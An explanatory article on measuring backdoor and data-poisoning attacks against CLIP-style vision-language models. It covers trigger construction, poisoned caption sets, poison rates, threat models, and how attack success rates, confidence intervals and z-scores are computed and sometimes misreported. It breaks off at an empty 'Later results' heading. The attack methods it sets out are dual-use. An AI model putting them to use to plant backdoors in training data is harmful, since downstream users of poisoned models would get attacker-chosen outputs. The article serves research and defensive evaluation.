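# How backdoor and data-poisoning attacks on vision-language models are evaluated

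## How do models learn from web captions, and how can that data be poisoned?

Vision-language models are machine-learning models trained on images together with text. Many are based on CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a method that OpenAI researchers published in 2021. CLIP learns from pictures and their captions on public web pages. Developers use software to collect millions of these pairs, and nobody reads them one by one, so a person who can change some of the pages can also change what the model learns. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately plants false examples so that a model trained on them makes a mistake the attacker has chosen.

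The mistake may affect a single picture that the attacker chose in advance. It may also be a backdoor, a learned rule that has no effect until an input contains a certain mark, called the trigger, and then makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer. To measure either kind, researchers poison a copy of a public dataset, train a model on it and count how often the planted mistake appears. They report this percentage, called the attack success rate, alongside the share of the dataset they poisoned.

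### Pairs, encoders and the contrastive loss

An image-caption pair is a picture and the text that came with it. The text is often alt-text, the HTML attribute that describes a picture for screen readers and for browsers that cannot show it. Caption quality varies a great deal. Among the dataset samples shown in *Conceptual 12M* (Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues, 2021), one caption reads "Hand holding a fresh mangosteen", while a photograph of jellyfish comes with hashtags, wallpaper keywords and signs of the zodiac. CLIP trains on both kinds of caption in the same way.

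The design comes from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) and has two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. The method scales every embedding to length one, so the inner product of two embeddings equals their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Radford and colleagues first tried to make a model predict the exact words of each caption, but found this slow. They switched to the easier task of matching the captions in a batch to their pictures. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so each picture had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

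The contrastive loss is the number that training tries to make small. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, a paper on removing backdoors, write it in this form:

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)
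$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs in the batch, $I_j$ is the embedding of the $j$-th image, $T_k$ is the embedding of the $k$-th caption, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. Each fraction can be read as the probability the model assigns to the correct match. The first sum compares all the captions for each image, and the second compares all the images for each caption.

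Suppose a batch has three pairs, showing a banana, a dog and a bicycle, and the encoders currently produce these similarities:

| | "a photo of a banana" | "a dog on a beach" | "a red bicycle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana image | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Dog image | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Bicycle image | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Take $\tau = 0.5$ to keep the numbers readable. For the banana image, the three exponentials are $e^{1.6} = 4.95$, $e^{0.4} = 1.49$ and $e^{0.2} = 1.22$. They add up to 7.67, so the correct caption gets a probability of 4.95/7.67, or 0.65, and contributes $-\log 0.65 = 0.44$ to the loss. The other two rows contribute 0.60 and 0.65. The three columns, read downwards, contribute 0.48, 0.60 and 0.60. The average of all six is a loss of 0.56. A model that guessed at random would score $\log 3$, about 1.10. (CLIP's temperature starts at 0.07 and changes during training. At 0.07 the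 banana image would already give its own caption a probability above 0.999.)

Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarities on the diagonal of this table and lower the rest. If an attacker replaces the banana image with a street scene but keeps the caption "a photo of a banana", and the similarity of the new pair is 0.1, the loss rises to 0.81 with the rest of the table unchanged. The quickest way to lower it again is to raise that 0.1, which means moving the street scene and the banana caption towards each other. Poisoning works because the formula treats a false pair the same way as a true pair that the model has yet to learn.

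### Zero-shot classification and the linear probe

After training, the encoders can sort images into classes without labelled examples of those classes, which is called zero-shot classification. For the three classes above, a user writes "a photo of a banana", "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a bicycle", and the text encoder embeds each description. The image encoder embeds the photograph to be classified. If its similarities to the three descriptions are 0.30, 0.23 and 0.16, the answer is "banana", the class with the highest similarity. Dividing the similarities by a temperature of 0.07 and normalising, as in one row of the loss, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

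The model can only choose from the list of classes it receives. Most poisoning experiments use the class list of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes, including "banana", so a random guess would pick the attacker's class once in a thousand tries. The wording around each label also affects accuracy. Radford and colleagues found that averaging the embeddings of 80 templates, such as "a photo of a big {label}", raised ImageNet accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a single template. These templates are public, and in some experiments the attacker uses them as poison captions, so the model trains on the same sentences that are used in the test.

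A linear probe is the other common test. The researcher keeps the image encoder fixed, runs labelled images through it and uses the embeddings to train a simple classifier that can only draw flat boundaries between classes. Radford and colleagues preferred this to retraining the whole network because retraining can hide what the encoder failed to learn during pretraining. A linear probe doesn't use the text encoder, so a false association found only in the text encoder could spoil zero-shot classification without affecting the probe's results.

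### Targeted poisoning and backdoors

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, ran the first such attacks on CLIP-style models and defined them in set notation. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the clean dataset and $\mathcal{P}$ the set of poisoned pairs. The victim trains on the union, $\mathcal{X}' = \mathcal{X} \cup \mathcal{P}$. Attackers pick a target label, the class they want the model to output, such as "banana", which Bansal and colleagues, among others, use. They also need a caption set $C$, which in this example is a list of texts that mention bananas.

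In targeted poisoning, the attacker takes one image $x'$, say a particular photograph of a dog, and attaches many captions to it:

$$
\mathcal{P}_{\text{targeted}} = \{(x', c) : c \in C\}
$$

If the attack works, the model classifies that photograph as a banana and goes on recognising other dogs. A backdoor uses many different images $x_i$ and adds the same trigger, $bd$, to all of them:

$$
\mathcal{P}_{\text{backdoor}} = \{(x_i \oplus bd,\; c) : x_i \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{subset}},\; c \in C\}
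$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "with the trigger applied". The images of dogs, streets and kitchens share only the trigger, so the model learns to associate the trigger with bananas. The attacker can then apply it to any picture, including one that was not in the training data.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, give a general formula for applying a trigger: $x' = m \odot \Delta + (1-m) \odot x$, where $x'$ is the triggered image, $x$ is the original image, $\Delta$ is the trigger pattern, $m$ is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A mask that is 1 in one corner and 0 elsewhere pastes a patch onto the image. A mask with a small value everywhere blends a faint pattern into the whole image. The standard patch in Carlini and Terzis measures 16 by 16 pixels on a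 224-by-224 image, about half a percent of the area.

An attacker can build the caption set by searching the training data for every caption that contains the target word, or by using the 80 zero-shot templates. The search returns some poor matches. For the label "basketball", Carlini and Terzis found a caption about a basketball hoop on the side of a house, but enough of the captions were right for the attack to work. They allowed the templates in targeted poisoning but not in backdoor attacks, where they wanted to assume less about what the attacker knows. A clean-label attack leaves the captions unchanged. The attacker adds the trigger only to images whose captions already mention the target label, such as "banana", so every caption stays true.

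The poison count is the number of poisoned pairs, $|\mathcal{P}|$, and the poison rate is that count divided by the size of the whole training set, $|\mathcal{P}|/|\mathcal{X}'|$. In a dataset of 3 million pairs, 300 poisoned pairs give a rate of 0.01%, and three give 0.0001%. Some experiments add new pairs, while others, including those of Bansal and colleagues, overwrite existing ones, but at such low rates both methods give the same rate after rounding. Whether one counts samples or pairs can matter more. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) poisoned 25 samples of a dataset in which each image has several captions. This produced 125 poisoned pairs, from which they computed their rate of 0.08%.

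### Why the attacker's control is indirect

An ordinary supervised classifier trains on images with fixed labels, so an attacker can label a dog "banana" and directly train the model to give that output. CLIP trains on image-caption pairs instead. When an attacker supplies a pair, training brings the embeddings of its image and caption together, but the effect on predictions depends on the classifier that someone else later builds from CLIP's embeddings.

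Training can raise the similarity between a dog photograph and a banana caption by changing either encoder. It can move the photograph's embedding towards captions about bananas, which is what the attacker wants, but it can also move the caption's embedding towards photographs of dogs, or move both part of the way. If the attacker used one peculiar caption repeatedly, the text encoder could learn to place that caption near photographs of dogs. The loss would fall, but the embedding of "a photo of a banana" would stay where it was, so the model would still classify the dog as a dog.

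To remedy this, Carlini and Terzis propose varying the captions. If one photograph is paired with a hundred different banana captions, the text encoder would have to move a hundred caption embeddings, whereas the image encoder need only move one image embedding. The correctly captioned banana photographs in the dataset should also help the attacker, because they keep pulling the embeddings of banana captions back towards those of real bananas. In a backdoor attack, the equivalent shortcut is for the model to give the trigger more weight than everything else in the picture.

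Measurements of the embeddings fit this account and show that the image encoder learned the association. Bansal and colleagues took 500 ImageNet photographs, blended a trigger into a copy of each, and compared the image encoder's embeddings of the two versions. The average cosine similarity between a photograph and its triggered copy was about 0.8 in a model trained on clean data but only about 0.19 in the poisoned model, where the triggered copies formed their own cluster regardless of what they showed.

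The text encoder may also be poisoned. Yang and colleagues tested this by freezing one encoder at a time. Their attack ran in the opposite direction, from text to images, and aimed to make an image search for sheep return aeroplanes. They scored it by the rank of the first aeroplane in the results, averaged over many sheep captions.

| Encoders free to change during poisoned training | Average position of the first aeroplane |
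|---|---|
| Neither | 47.9 |
| Text encoder only | 3.5 |
| Image encoder only | 3.0 |
| Both | 2.2 |

When both encoders could change, image embeddings moved further than text embeddings, but either encoder alone could produce most of the attack's effect. The experiment is only partly comparable with Carlini and Terzis's, because Yang and colleagues further trained OpenAI's finished model and because their poison paired many captions with many images, so neither the images nor the captions offered an obvious shortcut. A cautious reading is that varied captions cause more of the change to happen in the image encoder, but not all of it.

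### What the attacker may do

A threat model defines what the attacker can see and change. In the usual one in this field, the attacker can only add image-caption pairs to the training data. The victim chooses the architecture, runs the training and decides how to use the trained model. Earlier attacks on labelled datasets needed such high poison rates that an attacker would have had to alter about a million images in OpenAI's dataset. Carlini and Terzis thought this unrealistic, so they also limited the quantity, considering attackers who can manage 100 to 10,000 times fewer.

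Papers differ in what they assume the attacker knows. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) assumes the attacker knows the architecture, the training algorithm and its settings. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) assumes the attacker knows none of these and cannot be sure that the poisoned pairs will reach the final dataset. The difference hardly matters for the simplest attacks, since pasting a patch on a picture requires no knowledge of the model.

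Under the second threat model, the attacker trains or alters the model and then releases it for others to download. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) starts from a clean image encoder and modifies it directly. One loss term pulls the embeddings of triggered images towards those of target-class examples, and another keeps the embeddings of ordinary images close to the originals. The paper applies this attack to OpenAI's own CLIP encoder without adding any pairs to the 400 million it was trained on. Such an attack has no poison rate in the sense above. Its success rate shows the danger of downloading a model from a stranger, but not how many web pages an attacker would have to change. Huang and colleagues classify the two threat models separately, as data-poisoning and training-manipulation attacks.

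Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, falls between them. The attacker may still only add pairs, but the poison rate now refers to the smaller dataset. The 125 pairs of Yang and colleagues were 0.08% of their fine-tuning data, but would be about 0.00003% of the 400 million pairs the model had already learned from. Recent threat models do not always separate these settings. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) defines the poison rate over "training or fine-tuning" data, and covers web-scraped datasets and outsourced training services in one list.

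### The datasets

Most of the experiments use one of a few public datasets, all far smaller than those behind the best-known models.

| Dataset | Image-caption pairs | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 3.3 million | Web alt-text, strictly filtered |
| CC12M | 12.4 million | Web alt-text, loosely filtered |
| YFCC subset | 15 million | Titles and descriptions on Flickr |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 400 million | Public internet sources; never released |
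| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion | Web alt-text, filtered with a CLIP model |

CC3M is the common name for Google's *Conceptual Captions*, which has 3,318,333 training pairs. Its makers cleaned the text heavily, such as by replacing the names of film stars with the word "actor". Google distributes the captions with web addresses instead of the images, so every user downloads the images from whoever controls those addresses at the time. For CC12M, Changpinyo and colleagues relaxed the filters to get more data, which made the captions less accurate. Two annotators judged 76.6% of a sample of 100 captions to be a good fit, compared with 90.3% reported for CC3M.

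The full YFCC (Yahoo Flickr Creative Commons) collection holds about 99.2 million photographs and 0.8 million videos uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr between 2004 and 2014, according to *YFCC100M* (2015). Many have a camera's file name for a title, so Radford and colleagues kept only the images with a title or description in natural English. Poisoning experiments use the resulting subset of 15 million images. To build the much larger dataset described in *LAION-5B* (2022), Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues started with some 50 billion images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They discarded about 90% of them, mostly because an existing CLIP model scored the picture and text as too dissimilar. Of the remaining pairs, 2.32 billion are in English. A subset called LAION-400M matches the size of OpenAI's private dataset.

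OpenAI's dataset is thus about 120 times the size of CC3M, and LAION-5B about 1,760 times. Radford and colleagues' best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly without labelled examples, while the CC3M models that Bansal and colleagues poisoned, which also used a smaller image encoder, classified about 19% correctly. Researchers prefer small datasets largely because training on them takes less compute. Carlini and Terzis needed roughly 100 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to train a model on CC3M and 600 on the YFCC subset, and they trained 32 models for a single backdoor setting. OpenAI's largest vision transformer, one of the two types of image encoder it tried, took 12 days to train on 256 processors of the same type, or about 74,000 GPU-hours.

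## What does an attack success rate measure?

An attack success rate (ASR) is the number of trials in which the planted mistake appears, divided by the total number of trials. Papers differ in what they count as a trial. It may be a whole training run, which takes about 100 GPU-hours on CC3M, or a single test picture, which takes a fraction of a second. An ASR of 50% can therefore mean that the mistake appeared in half of the training runs or on half of the test pictures.

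### Targeted poisoning: counting models or counting images

A targeted attack concerns one image, so on any one model it either works or fails. To get a percentage, Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models on poisoned data and counted those that gave the chosen image $x'$ the attacker's label $y'$:

$$
\text{ASR}_{\text{models}} = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{m=1}^{32}\mathbf{1}\left[f_m(x'_m)=y'_m\right]
$$

Here $f_m$ is the classifier built from the $m$-th model, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Each image was drawn at random from CC3M's validation set, and each label from ImageNet's classes. The result estimates the chance that an attack on one image works when somebody trains a new model on the poisoned data.

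Thirty-two such models take about 3,200 GPU-hours. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, gave this cost as their reason for a cheaper design. Their paper introduced a defence called RoCLIP. They put 16 attacks into one training set, each with its own image and its own random label, trained a single model and counted images:

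$$
\text{ASR}_{\text{images}} = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x'_k)=y'_k\right]
$$

Without a defence, 93.75% of the attacks worked. The same three researchers reused the design for a later defence, SafeCLIP, in *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2024).

Averaged over many training runs, the two rates should agree, as long as the 16 attacks don't interfere with one another. On a single run they can differ widely. Suppose that every attack succeeded in half of all runs, and none succeeded in the other half. The 32-model method would give about 50%, while the one-model method would give either 0% or 100%, depending on the run. Nobody has shown that CLIP behaves in this extreme way, but the one-model method could not detect it if it did.

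The RoCLIP figure also comes from a training set of 1 million pairs, a third the size of CC3M. The RoCLIP paper predicted that the smaller set would make the attack easier, so the 93.75% doesn't show that Carlini and Terzis's lower numbers are wrong.

### Backdoors: counting triggered images

A backdoor is supposed to work on any image, so one poisoned model offers as many trials as the researcher has test pictures. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) gives the usual definition. In the notation used above for triggers, it is:

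$$
\text{ASR}_{\text{backdoor}} = \frac{\left|\{x \in D_{\text{nt}} : f(x \oplus bd) = y_t\}\right|}{|D_{\text{nt}}|}
$$

$D_{\text{nt}}$ is the set of test images whose true class is not the target, and $y_t$ is the target label. Bansal and colleagues also exclude the target class. If the target is "banana", they don't count a triggered photograph of a banana, because the model should call it a banana anyway. The definition in the SafeCLIP paper covers all test images that carry the trigger, including those of the target class.

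How much this matters depends on the number of classes. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 pictures, 50 for each class. Let $a$ be the rate on the 49,950 pictures that don't show bananas, and $b$ the share of triggered bananas that the model labels "banana". Including the bananas gives

$$
\frac{49{,}950\,a + 50\,b}{50{,}000} = 0.999\,a + 0.001\,b,
$$

which differs from $a$ by at most a tenth of a percentage point. On a dataset with ten equal classes, such as CIFAR-10, the same formula becomes $0.9a + 0.1b$. A backdoor that did nothing at all could then score nearly 10%, just because the model still recognised the target class, and a true rate of 50% could appear as 55%.

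Small test sets raise a similar problem. The RoCLIP experiments measured backdoors on 300 random ImageNet images, so each image changes the success rate by a third of a percentage point. The paper's residual rates of 0.33% and 0.67% for defended models correspond to one and two images. A random sample of 300 includes at least one image of any given class about a quarter of the time, so a single "success" may be an image that actually belongs to the target class.

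The same arithmetic exposes an inconsistency. In the experiments on 100,000 pairs, one table puts the backdoor's success against the undefended model at 37.5% and another puts it at 42.3%, although the other figures that the two tables share for that model agree. On 300 images, 127 successes make 42.3%. No count makes 37.5%: 112 successes give 37.3% and 113 give 37.7%. (Six out of 16 would.)

Papers still word the definition of ASR differently. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) defines it as the accuracy of "making incorrect predictions on poisoned datasets". Read literally, this definition counts any error as a success, even if the model did not give the attacker's label. A model trained on CC3M that classifies 19% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly would then have an ASR of 81% even if the trigger had no effect. The paper calls its metric standard, so it probably uses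 the usual definition, but readers need to check this before comparing its numbers with those of other papers.

### Clean accuracy and the unpoisoned model

A model that answered "banana" to every picture would have a backdoor ASR of 100% for that target, but it would be useless. Researchers therefore also report clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test images that the poisoned model classifies correctly, and compare it with the accuracy of an unpoisoned model. Carlini and Terzis found no statistically significant drop in zero-shot accuracy in any model they poisoned.

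The comparison is harder to interpret when the attacker poisons a finished model by fine-tuning it. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 59.6% to 58.4%. Their comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned on the same number of clean pairs, so we can't tell how much of the drop, if any, the poison caused. Fine-tuning on CC3M captions could lower accuracy by about a point even without poison.

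Many papers leave out clean accuracy. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, most of them for ordinary image classifiers. Papers reported an ASR for about 65% of the defences published at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences, but reported clean accuracy for only about 48% and 39%, respectively. The review also found that papers use different names for the same metric and introduce new metrics without justifying them.

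The other companion measure is the ASR of a model that nobody has poisoned. The researcher applies the trigger to the same test images, runs them through a clean model $f_0$ and counts how often it gives the target label:

$$
\text{ASR}_0 = \frac{\left|\{x \in D_{\text{nt}} : f_0(x \oplus bd) = y_t\}\right|}{|D_{\text{nt}}|}
$$

An attack accounts only for the part of its attack success rate (ASR) that exceeds the clean model's ASR. Random guessing would put this baseline near 0.1% with 1,000 classes and near 10% with ten. It can be higher if the clean model overuses the target label or if the trigger looks like the target. For example, a model with no backdoor might answer "banana" when a yellow crescent is pasted onto a photograph. Bansal and colleagues measured a baseline of 0% on OpenAI's CLIP, so the attack accounts for all of the 94.6% they report after poisoning. *BadCLIP++* (2026),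 which compares 13 attacks on the same model, prints a dash in place of the clean model's ASR. This omission hardly matters for an attack that scores 97%, but it matters more for two of the attacks, which score below 3%.

### How uncertain is the number?

The 93.75% in the RoCLIP paper is 15 images out of 16. With the defence switched on, the rate was 12.5%, or two out of 16. A 95% confidence interval shows which true rates are compatible with so few trials. The standard method, due to Clopper and Pearson, keeps every rate under which the observed count would not be too unusual, allowing 2.5% at each end. If each attack succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of two successes or fewer is

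$$
(1-p)^{16} + 16\,p\,(1-p)^{15} + 120\,p^2(1-p)^{14}.
$$

At $p = 0.383$ the three terms are 0.0004, 0.0044 and 0.0204, which add up to 0.025, so the upper end of the interval is about 38%. The matching calculation for two or more successes puts the lower end at 1.6%. The table shows intervals calculated this way for this result and four others.

| Measurement | Successes | ASR | 95% interval |
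|---|---|---|---|
| RoCLIP paper, targeted, no defence | 15 of 16 | 93.75% | 70% to 99.8% |
| RoCLIP paper, targeted, with defence | 2 of 16 | 12.5% | 1.6% to 38% |
| SafeCLIP paper, targeted, with defence | 0 of 16 | 0% | 0% to 21% |
| RoCLIP paper, backdoor, no defence | 234 of 300 | 78% | 73% to 83% |
| Bansal and colleagues, clean-label backdoor, no defence | about 41,750 of 49,950 | 83.58% | 83.3% to 83.9% |

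The fall from 15 successes to two is far too big to be explained by the choice of images, but a difference between two and zero could be. The SafeCLIP paper lists RoCLIP at 0% on a dataset of 1 million pairs, where the original paper had 12.5%, or two successes in 16 attacks. The settings differed somewhat, but chance alone could explain the gap. If two successes fall at random among 32 attacks, both land in the same group of 16 about 48% of the time. Even 32 trained models don't give a precise rate. For 13 successes out of 32, or 41%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 59%.

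The last interval in the table is less than a point wide, but it describes only the one model that Bansal and colleagues tested. It says how closely 49,950 images pin down that model's behaviour on all similar images. Someone who trained again on the same poisoned data would start from different random weights and see the pairs in a different order, and the 49,950 images carry no information about how much that would change. With $R$ training runs and $n$ test images for each, the variance of the average ASR is roughly

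$$
\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R} + \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{R\,n},
$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation of the true ASR from run to run, and the bar denotes an average over runs. Adding test images shrinks only the second term. Suppose the average ASR is 50% and runs differ by 10 points. One run tested on 300 images gives a standard error of 10.4 points, and one run tested on 49,950 images gives 10.0. Eight runs tested on 300 images each bring it down to 3.7.

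The size of $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ for CLIP is mostly unknown because most groups train one model for each setting. Evidence from other models suggests that it is small when the ASR is close to 100% and can be large at intermediate ASRs. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) retrained small classifiers on CIFAR-10 with four additional random seeds, at a poison rate of 5%, which was high enough to establish the backdoors firmly. For three of four attacks, the ASR changed by less than half a percentage point.

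The attack success rate (ASR) of a less stable attack can depend partly on the random seed and on when training stops. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) studied a setting where several organisations train one model together, each holding different features of the same records. Some attacks there succeeded under one seed and failed under another, or worked after one pass through the data and failed after the next. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) poisoned small add-on modules for language models. In its first sweep, which used one seed per setting, the ASR jumped from 1.7% at 10 poisoned examples to 100% at 25. The paper points out that one seed per setting is not enough to distinguish a real threshold from a noisy gradual rise, and it followed up with a finer sweep over several seeds.

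A CLIP backdoor score of 99% from one run therefore probably generalises to other runs with the same target and trigger. A score of 40% or 60% from one run is much weaker evidence of how other runs would score, however many test images were used. Even the high scores may depend on the target label, which Bansal and colleagues kept at "banana" throughout.

### The backdoor z-score

Carlini and Terzis needed only 32 models for their whole targeted poisoning experiment, because one model can hold several targeted attacks at once. They could put only one backdoor in each model, so they needed 32 models for every backdoor setting, and testing three poison rates took roughly 10,000 GPU-hours. They wanted a measure that would stabilize with fewer runs so they could study how patch size, poison count and model size affect a backdoor.

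Carlini and Terzis called it the backdoor z-score. It compares how similar two images' embeddings are when both carry the trigger with how similar they are when neither does. The paper prints the definition as

$$
\left(\underset{u,v}{\text{Mean}}\left[\langle f(u \oplus bd), f(v \oplus bd)\rangle\right] - \underset{u,v}{\text{Mean}}\left[\langle f(u), f(v)\rangle\right]\right)\cdot\left(\underset{u,v}{\text{Var}}\left[\langle f(u), f(v)\rangle\right]\right)^{-1}
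$$

where $u$ and $v$ are images from the dataset and $f$ is now the image encoder. This formula divides by the variance, but a z-score is by definition a number of standard deviations, and the paper's own figures fit only the standard deviation. In one poisoned model, two ordinary images had a typical similarity of 0.1 and two triggered images 0.78, which the paper describes as five standard deviations. The difference is 0.68, so the standard deviation must be about 0.136. Its square, the variance, is about 0.018, and dividing by that would give a score of about 37. The scores that the paper reports for working backdoors lie between 2.5 and 5.9. Anyone who recomputes the metric should take the square root of the last term. On that model the scale also has a ceiling, since similarity cannot exceed 1: the highest possible score is (1 − 0.1)/0.136, or about 6.6.

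The z-score varies less than the ASR because it is calculated from embedding similarity, without the final yes-or-no decision. When triggered images lie near the boundary between "dog" and "banana", a small shift in their embeddings can change the answer for a large share of them while hardly changing the average similarity. Carlini and Terzis used eight models per setting instead of 32, so their main comparison, with five poison rates and two ways of placing the patch, took 80 training runs instead of 320. To justify replacing the ASR with the z-score, they showed that the probability that two ImageNet images share a label rises exponentially with the similarity of their embeddings.

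The scores also give some direct evidence of how much CLIP runs differ. With an image model of 5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), some runs scored 5.4 and others 0.3. The model learned the backdoor in some runs and not in others, so an average score would not describe any of them. With 30 million parameters, every run scored between 5.1 and 5.9.

The z-score measures whether triggered images cluster together, not where the cluster lies, because its formula contains no target label, caption or text encoder. If the trigger gathered every image tightly around the embeddings of street scenes, the z-score would be high but no image would be classified as a banana. Several of the paper's charts are captioned "attack success rate" where the text reports z-scores, which can mislead readers. The paper's findings on patch size, dataset size and model size come from z-scores,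 so they are good evidence that the model learned to respond to the trigger, but they can't be converted into a percentage of images on which the attack succeeds.

### Why zero-shot and linear-probe results differ

A backdoor's success also depends on the classifier built on top of the encoder. Carlini and Terzis tested a zero-shot classifier and a linear probe, which they trained on the embeddings of 50,000 ImageNet images. In targeted poisoning, the probe was vulnerable if and only if the zero-shot classifier was. With backdoors, however, the zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable while the probe was not. They left the reason open.

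*BadCLIP++* shows how wide the gap can be. For its data-poisoning attacks, it fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on 500,000 CC3M pairs, of which 1,500 were poisoned to make the model answer "banana", and measured each attack both ways on ImageNet. These are seven of its 13 attacks:

| Attack | Method | Zero-shot ASR | Linear-probe ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 97.00% | 0.19% |
| Blended | Faint pattern over the whole image | 99.62% | 0.01% |
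| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | 98.37% | 0.00% |
| TrojVQA | Changes to image and text together | 98.25% | 1.07% |
| BadEncoder | Direct modification of the encoder | 88.97% | 1.38% |
| BadCLIP | Trigger optimised for CLIP | 98.81% | 76.00% |
| BadCLIP++ | Trigger optimised for CLIP | 99.99% | 87.43% |

This is probably because the zero-shot classifier compares a triggered image with captions, while the probe learned its boundaries from real photographs. Poisoning can move the embeddings of triggered images closer to those of banana captions without placing them among those of banana photographs.

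Suppose a simplified embedding has two numbers. The first measures agreement with banana captions, and the second measures a visual quality, such as smooth yellow skin, that separates photographs of bananas from the rest. Real bananas might be at (0.3, 0.6), dogs at (0.1, −0.6) and triggered dogs at (0.8, −0.5). The zero-shot classifier relies on the first number, so it labels triggered dogs as bananas. The probe labels them as dogs because it has learned to rely on the second number, where real photographs differ most.

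The results for BadCLIP++ fit this account. It moves the embeddings of triggered images towards the average embedding of real images of the target class, and it keeps the highest score under the probe. BadEncoder fits less well. It also pulls triggered images towards examples of the target class, yet its score falls to 1.38%. An attack on the encoder can still succeed in both tests. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024) modified CLIP's image encoder directly and reached 100% in both on Caltech 101, a dataset of about a hundred kinds of object, with almost no change in clean accuracy. So not every attack scores lower under a linear probe, and a low probe score for one attack doesn't show that a company is safe when it builds its own classifier on a downloaded encoder.

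Attack success is also hard to measure with probes when the new dataset lacks the target class. For example, a classifier of pet breeds cannot output "banana". In such cases, *BadCLIP++* counts outputs in a related broader class if one exists. Otherwise, it counts how many triggered images receive the most common answer.

These substitutes need a baseline more than the ordinary ASR does. On Oxford-IIIT Pet, a dataset of 37 breeds, all 13 attacks score between 55% and 73%, including the two that scored below 3% in zero-shot classification. The paper uses "dog" as a target alongside "banana", and 25 of the 37 breeds are dogs. If any dog breed counts as a success, a model that ignored the trigger would score about two-thirds. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits, one attack has a most-common-answer rate of 5.92%. With ten possible digits, the most common answer must cover at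 least 10% of the images, so this figure must measure something other than what the paper describes.

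## How few poisoned pairs are enough, and why do papers disagree?

In 2021, 300 poisoned pairs among 3 million gave CLIP a backdoor that worked about half the time. In 2023, another group used 75 poisoned pairs in the same dataset and got a backdoor that worked 95% of the time. Both groups trained the same type of image encoder from scratch and used a small patch as the trigger. They differed in poison captions, target labels and most training settings, and nobody has yet varied all of these one at a time.

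### The experiments of 2021

Carlini and Terzis trained their models with open-source CLIP code on CC3M and on the YFCC subset. The image encoder was a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and the text encoder was a transformer. They trained for 30 epochs, or passes through the dataset, with 1,024 pairs per batch. On CC3M this comes to 3,000,000 × 30 / 1,024, or about 88,000 weight updates.

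The targeted poisoning experiments used between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs for a random image and target class. With three poisoned pairs in CC3M, the attack succeeded 40% of the time. Over the whole of training, the chosen image appeared 90 times among 90 million image-caption pairs. On YFCC, the attack succeeded 20% of the time with 15 poisoned pairs in 15 million.

A few pairs can be enough because the test uses the same picture that the attacker put into the training data. Carlini and Terzis expected this to work because neural networks overfit their training examples, and CLIP-style models show a larger gap between training and test performance than ordinary classifiers. A backdoor has to work on pictures that were not in the training data, which takes more poisoned pairs.

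For the backdoor, they pasted a checkerboard patch into the upper left corner of each poisoned image and each test image. They trained 32 models at each of three poison rates, which took about 10,000 GPU-hours. At a poison rate of 0.01%, or 300 pairs, the attack success rate was about 50%.

This 50% could be a share of models or a share of images. Carlini and Terzis write that they followed the same protocol as in targeted poisoning, where they counted models. If they also counted models here, the attack worked on 16 of 32. The figure could instead be an average over many triggered images, with each model fooled by about half of them. Later groups counted images.

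The lowest of the three rates is also in doubt. The paper's text lists 0.0005%, 0.01% and 0.05%, which would be 15, 300 and 1,500 pairs on CC3M. But the caption of the matching chart gives a range of 150 to 1,500 examples, and 150 pairs are 0.005% of the dataset, so the 0.0005% in the text probably has one zero too many. The smallest backdoor in the paper's other experiments used 75 pairs, so the paper is not good evidence that 15 were ever tried.

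Carlini and Terzis thought that future researchers would not need to repeat all this work. They advised training just a few models under the settings they had found to work best.

### Later results

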